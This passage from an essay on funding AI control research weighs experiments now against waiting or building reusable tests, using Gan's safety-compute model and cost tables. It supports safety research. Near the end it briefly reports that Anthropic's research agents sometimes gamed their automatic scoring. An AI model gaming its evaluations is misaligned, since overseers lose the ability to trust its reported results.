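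Publications are an even worse guide. For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Lennart Finke had a language model classify 59 OpenAI blog posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers by their titles. The safety share seemed to be rising at OpenAI and falling at Anthropic, contrary to the companies' reputations. Commenters pointed out that Anthropic publishes many of its safety results on a separate site that Finke had not included. They also objected that companies rarely publish research that improves their best models, so safety can be a large share of what a company publishes even if it is a small share of its research. Finke accepted that the measure had only a doubtful connection to what he wanted to know.

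Funders therefore can't tell from public figures whether companies neglect control research. They can be more confident that companies have little reason to provide things like tasks that any team can use, full records of runs, and tests of other developers' models. Grants for these are less likely to pay for work that a company would have funded anyway.

### The case for funding experiments now

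A funder with a fixed budget can pay for control experiments now, wait for better models, or build reusable tests first. Gan's paper gives a formal argument for acting early, although it is about how a company should use its compute, not how a funder should make grants.

In Gan's model, safety knowledge accumulates and reduces every later danger by the same proportion. The value of a little more knowledge at time t is therefore proportional to all the danger still to come:

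A(t) = ∫ λ(v) dv, from t to T

Here λ(v) is the danger per month at time v, given the knowledge the company will have by then, and T is the end of the dangerous period. Knowledge gained later protects against less danger because less danger remains.

Gan considers a scenario in which AI progress at full speed has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe within 18 months. Moving some compute from customers to safety at a constant rate lowers the chance to 58%. Moving more of it early, with the same total loss to customers, lowers the chance to 51%. Under this second plan, safety's share of all compute starts at more than a third and falls back to its original 5% by halfway through the advance in capability.

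The 75% is an assumption, so these are not forecasts. The model also assumes that old knowledge keeps its value, which is doubtful for control experiments. Gan notes that if knowledge becomes less useful against stronger models, only the part that carries over should count. A failure rate measured today may carry over very little, but a good set of tasks or an experienced team should carry over much more.

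The table shows how far the frontier could move while a funder waits for a result. The right-hand column assumes that the rate of progress has doubled, which is METR's estimate for Anthropic (with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate), according to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Much of the evidence for the faster rate comes from unreleased models, and Zvi concedes that public models alone could support a less dramatic reading.

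| Time from call to result | Frontier moves at 15 points a year | At 30 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 7.5 | 15 |
| 12 months | 15 | 30 |
| 24 months | 30 | 60 |

A two-year grant to measure the failure rate of one pair of trusted and untrusted models would produce its result after the frontier had advanced by at least twice the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

Faster progress makes results go out of date sooner, but it may also bring dangerous models sooner, which is the best reason not to wait. Funding experiments now makes most sense if a funder expects such models within a year or so, or if a developer will use the result for a decision it has to make this month. It also makes sense if the main benefit is practice. Redwood Research took up to nine months after GPT-4's release to produce the first control paper, and a team with no experience might take longer. If that team started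 only when a dangerous model appeared, the model could have been in use for some time before the team had a result.

### The case for waiting

Waiting gives a funder a stronger adversary, better methods and perhaps cheaper research. A rough rule compares it with acting now. Let r be the value of today's result when it is needed, as a fraction of a fresh result's value. Let q be the chance that a fresh result would arrive in time, and k how many times as much research the same money will buy later. Waiting is better if

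q × k > r

Suppose today's result will keep 30% of its value. If the same money will buy as much research later as it does now, waiting is worthwhile when the chance of a timely result is above 30%. If that chance is 20%, the funder should act now unless the same money will buy more than one and a half times as much research later.

Falling token prices won't raise k much for short experiments, because model use is under 5% of their cost. Automating the researchers' work could raise k a lot. In the weak-to-strong study where Anthropic's agents beat two human researchers, $18,000 of compute paid for 800 hours of the agents' work, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. That is about $22 an hour.

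In Gan's model, rapid growth in the productivity of safety research can reverse the argument for acting early. Productivity would have to more than triple over the 18 months, and even that might not be enough by itself. A funder who expects AI agents to make safety researchers ten times as productive within a year has a good argument for saving most of the money for later.

But automation may speed up capability research at least as much, which would bring dangerous models closer and lower q. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) explains that existing data, mostly benchmark scores, may not show whether automation helps capability more than safety, and proposes measurements that would. Until somebody takes those measurements, a plan to wait for automated safety research relies on a guess about which effect is larger.

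The rule also treats q as fixed, but q depends on what funders do beforehand. If nobody pays for teams and test environments now, fewer people will be able to produce a new result quickly when it is needed. One funder can safely wait while others keep funding the field, but if all of them wait, the later results they expect may never come.

### The case for reusable tools first

Building tests first avoids part of this problem, because tasks and software can outlast the models. In the earlier budget of about $107,000 for comparing two safeguards, $40,000 paid for writing 200 tasks. If another team can reuse the tasks and software, repeating the experiment with a new pair of models might cost about $27,000: $5,000 for model use, $1,800 for checking runs and $20,000 for two researchers for one month.

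$214,000 would pay for two experiments built from scratch. If the tasks were reusable, it would pay for the original experiment and four repeats, covering five pairs of models instead of two. Results from several pairs would also show how the failure rate changes as the adversary improves.

The savings are smaller if tasks need replacing. METR removed or changed 40% of its tasks after ten months. If 40% of the control tasks had to be rewritten each time, a repeat would cost about $43,000, and the second $107,000 would pay for two repeats. Tests can also become too easy. CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can reproduce published research results. Anthropic reports that models scored about 20% on it in 2024 and had saturated it 15 months later. A funder who pays for a test should therefore expect to keep paying for harder versions.

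This option depends on other teams using the tools. A test environment that only its builders understand is little better than a single experiment, and a public one may end up in the training data of the models it is meant to test. Grants could require clear documentation, full records of every run and a set of unpublished tasks. The tools also need long-term maintenance, which researchers on short grants often can't provide.

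Reusable tests are valuable even to a funder who believes that AI agents will soon do most of the research. Anthropic's agents relied on automatic scoring and sometimes gamed it, so automated researchers may need better tests than human researchers do. Writing those tests before such agents are widely available would let safety research benefit from the agents sooner.

Most funders would do well to spend first on tasks, records and a few experienced teams, and to reserve some money for runs when an important new model comes out, because a new call for proposals could take another seven months. Teams should also arrange access in advance, since the reserve won't help if they can't use the new model as an adversary. In the meantime, they can test the environment on open-weight models.

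The size of the reserve should depend mostly on when the funder expects dangerous models to arrive. A funder who expects them in ten years can leave most of the money unspent and concentrate on training people. If the funder expects them by next summer, it should spend nearly everything now, including on runs with the strongest models available, and accept that some tools will be unfinished and many numbers rough.
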